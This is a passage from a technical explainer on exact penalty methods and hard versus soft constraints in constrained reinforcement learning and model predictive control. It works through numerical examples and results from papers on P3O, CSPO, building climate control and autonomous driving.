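If w is above the multiplier of the cost limit, every solution meets the limit and has the highest reward among the policies that do. Because all the constraints are linear, the theorem holds even if no policy has a cost strictly below the limit. It also covers the global optimum, so there is no higher threshold like the one in the cosine example.

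Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure whatever happens, but they do not prove it. The linear program settles the case of finite problems. Let c count failures and set d = 0. Since c is never negative, the L1 penalty is again a fixed amount per failure, and some finite amount makes every optimal policy safe from the given starting states. That amount may be very large. If an action has a reward of 1 and fails once in a million tries, the penalty per failure must be above a million.

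The designer can choose w without solving the linear program by using the earlier bound based on a point inside the limits. Action B earns 0 and is 0.005 below the risk limit, and no policy can earn more than 1, so the multiplier is at most (1 − 0)/0.005 = 200. In a longer task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 10. If a known policy's expected cost is 0.1 below the limit, the bound is 10/0.1 = 100.

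Researchers have applied the same theorem to other parts of reinforcement learning. Milosevic and colleagues use it for the smaller constrained problem their algorithm solves at each policy update. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies hinge penalties to a linear program that estimates how much reward will follow each action. It proves that these penalties are exact at any weights above the largest multipliers, but only when the program stores a separate value for each state and action, not when a neural network estimates the values.

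### What the multiplier means

The multiplier of a cost limit is the extra expected reward per unit of extra expected cost. In the two-action problem it is 100, because raising the risk limit from 0.005 to 0.006 lets the agent choose A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward.

Suppose there is also an action C, which pays 2 and fails with probability 0.05.

| Limit on risk | Best policy | Expected reward | Multiplier |
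|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Half A, half B | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.03 | Half A, half C | 1.5 | 25 |
| 0.06 | Always C | 2 | 0 |

The multiplier falls as the limit loosens, because the agent first uses the actions with the most reward per unit of risk. In a finite problem the multiplier takes only finitely many values, so one weight can be exact for every limit that some policy can meet, and here any weight above 100 is enough.

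The designer can use the multiplier to check the limit. At a limit of 0.005, preventing one more failure on average means giving up 100 units of reward. If a failure does more harm than that, the limit is too loose. The penalty weight doesn't express how bad a failure is. Even with an L1 weight of 1,000, the agent behaves as if failures up to the limit did no harm.

A limit on expected cost can also lead to strange policies, and an exact penalty reproduces them. Suppose action D gives a reward of 200 but always fails. It gives more reward per unit of risk than A or C, so with a limit of 0.005 the best policy is to choose D once in 200 times and B otherwise. The expected reward is 1, twice as much as from mixing A and B, but the agent deliberately causes an occasional failure and does nothing useful the rest of the time. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticize the framework for this in *Utility-Constrained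 Policy Optimization*, noting that an optimal policy may mix rare catastrophes with overcautious behaviour.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead limit the expected amount by which individual runs exceed a cost budget. In a simulated driving task, their agent with an ordinary limit on average cost met that limit but often exceeded the budget in single runs, sometimes by more than double. With the new limit, it exceeded the budget less and earned only slightly less reward. The new limit works for costs that build up during a run, because a policy can stop taking risks once it has used most of its budget. It would not help in the choice between A, B and D, where a single failure uses up the whole budget.

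## Do exact penalties still work when the policy is trained from samples?

An exact penalty can keep a learned policy near its limit, but the exact penalty theorem no longer guarantees that the policy meets it. At most, the theorem covers an idealized version of each training update. Sampling noise shifts the point where training settles, and training a neural network can get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit, however large the penalty weight.

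### An exact penalty for each update

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to use the theorem in deep reinforcement learning. Its method, P3O, builds on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records the results. It then estimates the *advantage* of each recorded action, which is how much more reward follows from that action than from the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. The update makes actions with high advantages more likely.

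P3O estimates a cost advantage for each action in the same way. With one limit d, its update minimizes

−E[r·A_R] + κ·max(0, E[r·A_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C − d))

Here E is an average over the recorded actions, and r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages, J_C is the old policy's expected discounted cost, and κ is the penalty weight. The second argument of the max is 1 − γ times an estimate of how far the new policy will exceed the limit. For example, if γ = 0.99 and J_C is 5 above the limit, the penalty reaches zero once the update brings E[r·A_C] down to −0.05.

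In their first theorem, Zhang and colleagues state that this update has the same solutions as the hard-limit version if κ is at least the largest multiplier. As in the general theorem, κ actually has to be strictly larger. Their proof also relies on the constrained solution minimizing the Lagrangian, which it may not do here because the problem is nonconvex in the neural network's parameters.

The second theorem concerns the data. The exact update would need an average over the situations that the new policy will encounter, but the recordings come from the old one. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error in the objective is at most

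(1 + κm)·C·√δ

where m is the number of limits, δ measures how much the policy's action probabilities have changed, and C depends on the discount and the size of the advantages. With one limit, raising κ from 20 to 40 almost doubles this bound, so the policy may change only about a quarter as much, as measured by δ, for the same accuracy. P3O keeps the changes small by *clipping*, which removes the incentive to move r outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

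In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle with an average cost of at most 50. P3O achieved a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, and the best of three rival methods achieved 232 at a cost of 35. In another test, a simple agent collected apples and could hit at most 0.5 bombs per run on average. P3O again achieved the highest reward, but the agent hit 0.51 ± 0.10 bombs per run.

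### Multipliers that change during training

Each policy update is a new optimization problem with its own multipliers. A constraint's multiplier is zero while the policy is far inside the limit and becomes positive once the limit restricts how much reward the update can gain. The multiplier also scales with the reward, so a penalty weight that is large enough to be exact in one task may be far too small in another.

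Zhang and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to raise κ at every step of an update, up to a maximum. The other is to rescale all advantages to a standard deviation of 1, after which a fixed weight of 20 worked in their tests. With rescaling, the penalty for a violation keeps changing when measured in the original units. If reward advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and cost advantages one of 0.5, a weight of 20 gives a penalty of 20 × 5/0.5, or 200 units of reward per unit of cost. If the standard deviation of the reward advantages later shrinks to 1, the penalty falls to 40.

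Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization, a 2024 method, adapts the penalty automatically. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes it as using a separate neural network to generate the penalty. In that paper's tests on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method's average cost was under the limit on eight tasks (10.9 to 24.6) and exceeded it on the ninth (25.2).

Sometimes an update has no multiplier because no small change to the policy can meet the limit. If the current cost is 60, the limit is 25 and one update can lower the cost by at most 5, the hard-constrained update has no solution. The penalized update still has one, and with a large weight it lowers the cost by about as much as one update can. P3O can therefore start from an unsafe policy without a separate recovery procedure, although the theorem doesn't cover these updates.

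### Infeasible local optima

The linear program for a constrained Markov decision process has no bad local optima because its variables are state-action frequencies. A neural network's variables are its weights, and changing them to alter its behaviour in one situation usually affects its behaviour in others.

Suppose a robot passes two doors that it can't tell apart. Its policy has a single parameter x, the probability of turning left at each door. Two left turns cost nothing, two right turns cost 0.5, and one of each costs 1. The expected cost is therefore

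0.5(1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x)

If every route earns the same reward and the limit is 0.1, turning left at both doors is the obvious solution. But the expected cost is 0.5 at x = 0, rises to 0.67 at x = 1/3, then falls to zero at x = 1. A robot that starts with x below 1/3 and improves in small steps will learn to turn right at both doors, at five times the permitted cost. Raising the penalty weight makes the slope steeper but doesn't change its direction, so no weight removes this infeasible local optimum. This is the worst form of the gap between local and global thresholds.

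Training can also stall where there is no local optimum. This can happen in the earlier choice between action A (reward 1, failure risk 0.01) and the safe action B, with a risk limit of 0.005. Networks usually convert their outputs to probabilities with a *softmax* function. For two actions, an output z gives A the probability θ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With an exact weight of 200, the slope of the penalized objective in z is −θ(1 − θ) whenever the policy breaks the limit. At θ = 0.999, the slope is about −0.001. An algorithm that stops when the slope is this small will return a policy with almost twice the permitted risk.

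### Estimating which side of the limit the policy is on

The L1 penalty's slope depends on whether the expected cost is above the limit, but during training the algorithm has only an estimate of that cost. In P3O's circle task, each update used 30 runs of 1,000 steps. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 11, the average over 30 runs has a standard error of about 2.

Suppose the limit is 25, the true expected cost is 24, and batch averages are normally distributed around the true cost with a standard error of 2. The penalty should be inactive, but 31% of batches will have an average above 25, so the average slope of the penalty is 31% of its full value. If the true cost is 26, the average slope is only 69% of its full value.

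Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for each unit of expected cost. The multiplier is 1, so without noise any penalty weight above 1 makes the agent stop exactly at the cost limit of 25. With noise, training settles on average where the weight times the fraction of batches above the limit equals 1.

| Weight κ | Expected cost with standard error 2 | Expected cost with standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|
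| 1.25 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 20.3 | 22.7 |

As with Richards's smoothed penalty in predictive control, the agent exceeds the limit if the weight is less than twice the multiplier and stays below it if the weight is greater. Larger batches reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. With only one run per batch, the penalty applies to each run's own excess, which is a different objective.

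Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, note that plugging in the batch average of each constraint function does not guarantee convergence, so they keep a running estimate instead. At every step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the new batch's value and adds a correction for the latest parameter change, measured by evaluating the old and new parameters on the same data. This works if the data do not depend on the parameters. In reinforcement learning, a different policy produces different runs, so the algorithm would also have to reweight the data.

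### Large weights and noisy updates

A large weight also makes updates more erratic. In the example above with a weight of 100, about 99 batches in 100 fall below the limit and push the cost up with a slope of 1, while the remaining batch pushes it down with a slope of 99. The slopes average to zero, but their standard deviation is about 10, compared with 1 at a weight of 2. The algorithm needs smaller steps or larger batches to compensate.

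Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, used a quadratic penalty in a small grid world to measure how much an unnecessarily large penalty weight slows training. Training took about 5,000 rounds at a weight of 1, 7,000 at 10 and 10,000 at 100. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, the final policies were almost equally good. Overestimating the weight was fairly harmless in this test, since a hundredfold increase only doubled the training time, but the general bounds are much less favourable.

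### Average cost and single runs

Even with perfect training, a limit on average cost does not limit the cost of each run. In P3O's apple-collecting task, a policy that hits one bomb in every second run meets the permitted average of 0.5 exactly, so a larger penalty weight would not make those runs safer.

### A limit that recedes

In *Central Path PPO*, Milosevic and colleagues keep P3O's penalty but let each update use only a fraction of the room left below the cost limit. They set this fraction to 5%, so if the limit is 25 and the current cost is 5, the next update may raise the cost to 6. If it does, the one after that may raise it to 6.95. At this rate, halving the distance to the limit takes about 14 updates. If the policy is above the limit, the method is the same as P3O.

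The aim is to avoid local optima on the limit. A policy that reaches the limit early has little freedom to move and may get stuck before it finds the most rewarding behaviour. The name refers to the *central path*, the sequence of solutions a barrier method produces as it weakens its barrier.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that the penalty is exact for each update if the optimization variables are the action probabilities. The idealized update is then a convex problem when the recorded situations are held fixed, and this convexity supplies the step that P3O's proof assumes. The theorem also requires a policy strictly inside the limit. It doesn't extend to the network's parameters, and Milosevic and colleagues give no convergence rate for training as a whole.

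They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, a penalty weight of 30 and five training runs per task. Overall, it achieved higher reward than earlier penalty methods based on PPO and stayed closer to the limits. Its average cost was below 25 on six tasks, but 37.9 on one navigation task and 53.4 on another. On a humanoid running task, it stayed far below the limit, with a cost of 1.2 and a reward of 5,389, while a method that adjusts a multiplier during training achieved a reward of 5,814 at a cost of 12.7.

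### A convergence rate for the hinge penalty

Yang and colleagues' theorem covers the whole of training, although it is not specific to policies. It assumes that the objective and constraints have bounded slopes and are *weakly convex*, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term would make them convex. It also assumes that wherever a constraint is violated, the combined slope of the violations is at least some positive number δ. The penalty is the weight β times the average violation over all constraints.

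The argument for exactness is short. Let L be the largest slope of the objective and ε the tolerance. At any point that breaks a limit, the slope of the penalty is at least βδ. If β is above (L + ε)/δ, the objective can't cancel this slope to within ε, so no infeasible point is nearly stationary. An algorithm that finds a nearly stationary point has therefore found one close to a feasible point that approximately satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. (In a nonconvex problem, those conditions don't guarantee an optimum, even a local one.)

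Both earlier examples violate the assumption about δ. In the two-door problem, the slope of the cost is zero at x = 1/3, a point that breaks the limit. In the softmax example, the slope of the risk approaches zero as the agent becomes certain to choose A. Yang and colleagues say that all penalty methods need some condition of this kind, and that it may only need to hold near the limit if training starts from a feasible point and takes small steps.

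The bound on the number of iterations grows in proportion to β⁶/ε⁶, where β is the penalty weight and ε is the tolerance. Halving ε or doubling β therefore multiplies the bound by 64. For a squared penalty, β has to grow as 1/ε, so the same analysis gives a bound that grows as 1/ε¹².

The two experiments involved classification rather than reinforcement learning. In one, a model had to have similar error rates for men and women at several decision thresholds. The hinge penalty met all the limits at a weight of 20, while a squared penalty needed 800. In the other, a vision model had to get better at recognizing fog in driving images without getting worse on five other weather conditions. There, the hinge penalty needed a weight of 10 and the squared penalty again needed 800.

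The theorem does not explain why a weight of 20 was enough in the first experiment. Yang and colleagues checked a sufficient condition for δ and found a value of about 0.0001 at the end of training, which must be divided by the number of limits. With 14 limits, two for each of seven thresholds, the theorem guarantees exactness only for weights above about 140,000 times the objective's largest slope. The condition may be far stricter than necessary, but a designer can't use it to choose a practical weight.

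### Hidden convexity

Wolf and colleagues obtain a global guarantee for a policy. Their agent maximizes the entropy of its state-action frequencies instead of an ordinary reward, so it explores by spreading its visits over situations and actions as evenly as possible. The constraint can limit any smooth convex function of those frequencies, such as the average cost or the difference from an expert's behaviour.

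This problem is convex in the frequencies but nonconvex in the policy's parameters, a combination called *hidden convexity*. If the current policy is not optimal, moving its frequencies a small step towards those of the best policy improves the penalized objective. If a small change in the parameters can always produce that step, no bad local optimum can exist. The two-door robot can't always take that step, because with a single x it can't mix "always left" with "always right".

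The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions and a policy flexible enough to make these steps stably from any parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify the second assumption for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each situation and action, provided every situation can occur at the start. They also bound the parameters, which excludes the nearly certain policies where the slope vanishes. They need strong duality to show that a small penalized objective implies a small violation. For a linear cost limit, strong duality holds if a feasible policy exists.

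Under these assumptions, the final policy is within ε of the best entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, both on average over the randomness of training. This takes about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε⁴ runs each, or 1/ε⁶ runs in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wolf and colleagues favour the exact penalty for problems with kinks, but their main guarantee is not an exact penalty result, because it uses a quadratic penalty whose weight grows as 1/ε. The quadratic penalty has its own sampling bias, because its slope is the product of the excess and the slope of the constraint, and the algorithm estimates both from the same runs. The large batches keep this bias small.

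A guarantee for the final policy is more useful than the average guarantees that Wolf and colleagues found in earlier work. A policy that alternates between costs of 15 and 35 during training averages 25, but every version is either too cautious or unsafe. They compared the penalty with a *primal–dual* method, which adjusts a multiplier while it trains the policy. In the last 1,000 rounds of training in the grid world, 97% of the penalty method's policies were within 0.1 of meeting the limit, compared with 65% for the primal–dual method. The figures were 97% and 70% on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving its track. The theorem doesn't cover this task because its states and actions are continuous.

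### The case against fixed penalties

Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, and that without them a policy becomes either too cautious or persistently unsafe. They add that large weights amplify errors in the estimated slopes, and that a fixed weight ignores how sensitive the cost is to the parameters. For example, if the cost is 2 above its limit, returning to the limit takes a parameter change of 0.5 when the slope is 4, but a change of 4 when the slope is 0.5.

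Their method, CSPO, combines a Lagrange multiplier with a correction that is active only above the limit. The correction is a squared penalty divided by the squared slope of the cost, so its strength adapts to the distance from the limit. CSPO therefore still uses a penalty, much as an augmented Lagrangian does. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction leaves the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of each constrained update unchanged, because the correction and its slope are zero at every feasible point. They also give a rate of 1/ε⁶ for approaching such a point, assuming smooth functions, bounded slopes and a strictly feasible policy.

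Noise in the cost estimate affects the multiplier less than the correction. CSPO changes the multiplier in proportion to the estimated excess, whether positive or negative, so random errors cancel over many updates. They don't cancel in the correction, which uses only the positive part of the estimated excess. When the true average cost is at the limit and the standard error is 2, that positive part averages 0.8 instead of zero. But if the correction pushes the average cost below the limit, the multiplier falls to compensate.

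CSPO's average cost was below the limit of 25 on all nine test tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it earned more reward than every other method that met the limit. On a hopping task, it earned 1,692 at a cost of 7, while P3O earned 1,255 at a cost of 24. CSPO also earned more than Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization on every task except a running task with a two-legged cheetah. On that task, CSPO earned 2,008, while the best method within the limit earned at least 2,871.

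These results support CSPO as a complete algorithm, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty weight. Zhang and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both report stable results over a wide range of weights, which conflicts with the claim that weights need careful tuning. CSPO also has its own setting, the fraction of the violation to remove at each update, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They acknowledge that the best value depends on the task and that the method needs accurate estimates of the cost's slope.

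### Updates, stationary points and deployed policies

The theorems apply to different stages of training, and only one of them bounds the violation of the final policy.

| Method | Proved for each update | Proved for the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | Exact, if the constrained solution minimizes the Lagrangian | Nothing |
| Central Path PPO | Exact in the action probabilities, with recorded situations held fixed | Nothing |
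| Hinge penalty of Yang and colleagues | No separate result | Close to a feasible point that nearly satisfies the first-order conditions |
| Quadratic penalty of Wolf and colleagues | No separate result | Near the global optimum, with a small expected violation |
| CSPO | Same first-order solutions as the constrained update | Near a first-order solution of the update problem |

The actual updates differ from those in the first two theorems. PPO clips the objective, uses the old policy's data and takes a limited number of gradient steps, so it rarely solves the update problem exactly. Small errors can also accumulate, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

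Yang and colleagues' guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all those produced during training, but engineers usually deploy the last policy or the one that tested best. Wolf and colleagues' guarantee covers the last policy, but only for finite problems and in the environment where it was trained.

For a neural network, the designer therefore has to measure the cost of the finished policy in new runs. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 2. The designer can then be reasonably confident that the expected cost is below 25 only if that average is about 21 or lower. The runs must be separate from those used to choose the policy, because the lowest measured cost among many candidates is probably low partly by luck.

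## Which engineering rules for hard and soft constraints transfer to learned agents?

Control practice suggests four rules: make a limit hard only if the controller can always meet it, soften the rest with an exact penalty, sacrifice performance before safety, and decide in advance which limit to relax first. A learned agent can follow one of these rules only if it has what that rule depends on.

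| Rule | What it needs | Does a learned agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hard only what can always be met | A model of what each action leads to, and a fallback action | For limits on its own actions, yes; for limits on outcomes, only with an added model |
| Soften the rest with an exact penalty | A measurable violation and a bound on the multiplier | Often the measurement, rarely the bound |
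| Let performance yield before safety | An action that is always safe, or a penalty that always outweighs the gain | Approximately, if training adapts the penalty |
| Decide which limit yields first | A measure of each violation and a way to protect higher-ranked limits | Often the measures, rarely the protection |

### Hard limits on outcomes

A policy can easily respect limits on its own actions, because its designers can choose an output function that never leaves the permitted range. A limit on an outcome, such as a room's temperature, is harder to respect, because the agent has to predict which actions will meet it.

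Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, studied this problem in simulated commercial buildings. They used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which a single policy controls the heating and ventilation of buildings it has not seen before. Its score is 0.6 times the comfort loss plus 0.2 times each of energy cost and carbon emissions, so lower is better. The requirement is that every zone of a building stays within its comfort band. They trained the same network with PPO in three ways:

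- With a *fixed penalty*, the reward is the challenge's own weighted sum.
- With an *adapted multiplier*, training raises the weight on comfort for as long as the average comfort loss exceeds a threshold.
- With a *projection*, a heat-balance model predicts which combinations of airflow and heating keep a zone within its band, and the nearest such combination replaces the policy's action.

The table gives the loss per step on four test scenarios, in thousandths, with the part due to comfort in brackets.

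| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Adapted multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projection protected comfort from the start, when the other two policies had about 150 times its comfort loss. But its total loss rose from about 1.3 million steps. Comfort stayed the same, while energy and carbon were 43% higher at 3 million steps than at 1.2 million. This happened in both long runs, and Chen and colleagues have not identified the cause. They suggest that PPO may credit the action the policy chose, although the building received the projected one. For instance, the projection may supply the same amount of heat whether the policy's choice was slightly too low or far too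 low, so the reward doesn't show which choice was better.

Sometimes no action can keep a zone within its band, for example while a cold building warms up. In the same study, a predictive controller with hard constraints then minimized the violation first and the cost second. The projection had no such fallback and left the policy's action unchanged.

The predictive controller used the same heat-balance model and scored 0.012 on the challenge's hidden test buildings, while the best of the three learned policies scored 0.035 after 1.2 million steps. An engineer whose model is good enough for projection should therefore check whether a learned policy is needed.

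### Exact weights and weak learning signals

Chen and colleagues also ran their predictive controller with an L1 penalty on temperature violations instead of hard constraints. The table shows the penalized controller's score divided by the hard-constrained controller's score.

| Penalty weight | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 1.039 |
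| 3,000 | 1.075 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 57.0 |

As the exact penalty theorem predicts, the two controllers coincide once the weight is large enough. But the multiplier depends on the building and the climate. A weight of 10,000 worked best on the training scenarios. On the unseen buildings, it was 11.6% worse than the hard constraint in Phoenix and no different from it in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A weight of 100,000 was large enough everywhere, but a controller with that weight behaves like one with hard constraints.

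The multiplier was about 0.15 in the units of the challenge's score, so giving up one unit of comfort saved 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon. The score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, four times as much. With a weight below 0.15, meeting the requirement exactly would be a mistake. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, a soft constraint beat the hard one by 28%.

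The fixed penalty in the PPO experiment was also well above the multiplier, but that policy never learned to keep the zones comfortable. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was weak. All zones share one reward per step, so a single overheated zone hardly affects it. Adapting the multiplier gave such violations more effect on the reward. In the two long runs, the weight on comfort rose from 0.6 to between 30 and 37, at least 200 times the multiplier that Chen and colleagues had estimated for the predictive controller.

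That weight was still rising at the end of training, although the predictive controller's comfort loss on the training scenarios was about half the allowed limit. The weight therefore probably grew because of how the policy learns, not because the limit was impossible to meet, and an engineer should not treat its final value as a measure of the trade-off between comfort and the controller's other goals. For a learned policy, the theorem's threshold is at best a lower bound on the weight that works in practice.

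Ramirez and colleagues tested fixed weights on a much smaller problem. A linear model had to sort 400 points into two classes, and its average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights on a weighted-sum penalty, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. None brought the average within a percentage point of the target. Weights of up to 1 left it between 50% and 54%, and weights of 2.15 or more raised it to 75% or higher.

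With a Lagrange multiplier that adapted during training, the model met the target at 15 of 20 step sizes from the same list. Its training accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight.

The multiplier settled at 1.83, and the six tested weights above that all overshoot the target when used in the weighted sum. At each of those six weights, an L1 penalty on the shortfall below 70% should have the constrained solution as at least a local minimizer. The experiment is therefore evidence against the weighted sum, but not against fixed weights in general.

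### What a lower weight can hide

Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability. A constraint sets a level, such as a fairness gap of zero, so anyone can check whether the finished model meets it, and relaxing the requirement means changing that number. A weighted sum has no such level, and developers can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. They may then report only the model's accuracy.

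An L1 penalty, which they exempt from their critique, keeps the required level in its formula, so an outsider can still check the result against it. But a lower weight can loosen the requirement here too. In the building study, cutting the L1 weight from 10,000 to 3,000 raised the comfort loss about sixfold on the training scenarios, even though the comfort band stayed the same. Developers who use an L1 penalty should therefore report the violations as well as the limit.

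Ramirez and colleagues respond to five counterarguments:

- *A penalty may describe the problem better.* They agree if the quantity is a preference, or if no clear threshold exists.
- *Fixed penalties are convenient.* An adapted multiplier fits into the same training code. It added about 5% to the running time in the classification task and under 2% when they trained a network with a limit on its size.
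- *Fixed penalties often work well enough.* An acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
- *Constrained training can be difficult.* It may oscillate or need extra settings, but the penalized problem is just as nonconvex and someone still has to choose its weight.
- *A constraint met in training may fail on new data.* A requirement enforced by a penalty may fail in the same way.

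The building study supports the last concern. Between 1.2 and 3 million steps, the comfort loss of the policy with the adapted multiplier kept falling in training but rose from 0.0006 to 0.0016 on the test scenarios.

The claim about convenience also depends on how many training runs it takes to find a fixed weight. In the task with the size limit, at most half of the network's connections could be active. Finding a weight that came within one percentage point of this limit took seven full training runs, whereas an adapted multiplier can reach it in one. Ramirez and colleagues add that cutting more connections than required hurts performance, but their figures show only a small drop in training accuracy, from 99.99% at the target to 99.97% with 25% of connections active.

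### Performance before safety

An optimization program with a barrier function can relax the performance requirement alone, but training a policy on rewards doesn't provide this separation. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared two substitutes for that separation on a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter model plans a car's path from camera images.

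The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures. Some policies trained directly on this score. Others trained on the weighted average, with adapted multipliers on the first three violations and a target rate of at most 1% for each. Ignoring traffic lights had no multiplier, but the starting model almost always obeyed them. The table covers the benchmark's ordinary driving scenes, except for its last column, which covers scenes where the car has to correct its course.

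| Training | No collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Score | Score, corrective scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Adapted multipliers | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Adapted multipliers with PPO | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The car made less progress and broke fewer limits with adapted multipliers, as the rule requires. Using the score as the reward led to more progress but also more collisions.

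Girgis and colleagues conclude that hard constraints make learning harder, but the score they describe as a hard constraint is a finite penalty. The agent can still take a path with a violation, and it loses only what that path would otherwise have earned. It can therefore trade safety for progress. A plan that would score 0.8 and has a 10% chance of a violation averages 0.72, and so does a plan that would score 0.9 with a 20% chance. The zero also removes information, since a path with one violation scores the same as a path with three. The result is weak evidence about constraints that act directly on the agent's actions, such as the projection in the building study, where comfort held steady while energy use grew.

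Adapting the multipliers did not make safety a hard constraint either. The target was to stay on the road in 99% of cases, but the best policy reached 93% in ordinary scenes and 83% in corrective ones.

### Ranking the limits

Ranked relaxation is hard to reproduce in training because the algorithm has only noisy estimates of each violation, and a single update changes all the violations at once.

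Adapted multipliers respond to how badly each limit is currently violated, not to its importance. Girgis and colleagues scale theirs so that the multipliers and the weight on the reward add up to 1, so each limit gains weight at the expense of the others. In the driving task, most of the weight first went to staying on the road. After about 2,500 steps, that limit was nearly satisfied but collisions had increased, and the weight on avoiding collisions rose sharply. An engineer who wants avoiding collisions to always take priority would need another method.

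Even fixed weights may not keep their order. Girgis and colleagues use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same task and divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. They found that training was more stable when they divided the reward and each violation by its own standard deviation before applying the weights. But this changes how much reward a violation offsets from group to group. Suppose that all weights are equal, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each group has eight answers. Each violation then offsets 0.60 units of reward if one answer breaks the limit, but only 0.40 if four do. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original objective exactly. A threshold calculated for that objective therefore no longer applies.

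They mention one method, GDPO, that comes closer to a ranking because it can keep some objectives inactive until others reach a minimum score. Chen and colleagues also cite lexicographic methods for reinforcement learning, which use priorities and tolerances. Neither study compares a fixed ranking of limits with adapted multipliers, so this rule has the least evidence of the four.

### Learning inside a predictive controller

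Engineers can also keep the soft-constrained controller and use learning for only part of it. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the optimal cost of the controller's plan from any state. During operation, the controller tries a range of inputs and picks the one with the lowest sum of immediate cost and predicted cost from the next state, so it no longer has to compute a plan.

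Softening the constraints makes the optimal cost easier to learn. The best action can jump between neighbouring states, for example from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, and an ordinary network can't reproduce a jump. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues prove that the optimal cost of the softened problem changes continuously under mild conditions. They also train separate networks for the ordinary cost and the slack penalty, because the penalty rises steeply.

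Their safety guarantee relies on a margin. The controller plans with limits that are tighter than the real ones by η, and the slack weight is ρ, so any state beyond the real limits has a penalty of more than ηρ. Let V be the highest cost of any state from which the controller can meet the tightened limits, and ε the network's largest error. The system respects the real limits from all of these states if

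ηρ ≥ V + 4ε

and the immediate cost is above 2ε wherever the tightened limits cannot be met but the real ones still hold. The first condition ensures that, even with its errors, the network never makes a state beyond the limits look as cheap as a safe one.

In a simulation of a mass on a spring, η was 0.3, ρ was 1,000 and V was at most 154, so the first condition allows an error of up to 36.5. The other condition allows only about 0.25. After training on 729 states, the network had an error of about 0.001, though this was estimated from 1,000 random states and isn't a proven bound. Choosing an input took one millisecond on a laptop. The guarantee also assumes an exact model of the system, and the simulated system has only two state variables.

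*BP-MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2023) uses learning to tune the controller instead. It simulates a complete run, calculates how each setting in the controller's objective affected the total cost, and adjusts the settings to lower that cost. Because the new settings might leave the controller without a plan, it softens the state limits and keeps the input limits hard.

This takes two exact penalties, one inside the controller on the slack in each plan and one in the tuning objective on the slack over the whole run. If the tuning problem is calm at the solution and both penalty weights are large enough, the tuned controller would always have a feasible plan even if its constraints were hard, and the run would respect every limit.

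Zuliani and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to travel 3 metres while balancing a pole, with tight limits on its speed and the pole's tilt.

| Controller | Total cost | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 377.4 | 0.7 |
| Tuned, with a penalty on slack over the run | 390.8 | 0 |
| Tuned, without that penalty | 181.0 | 43.8 |
| Best possible within the limits | 380.2 | 0 |

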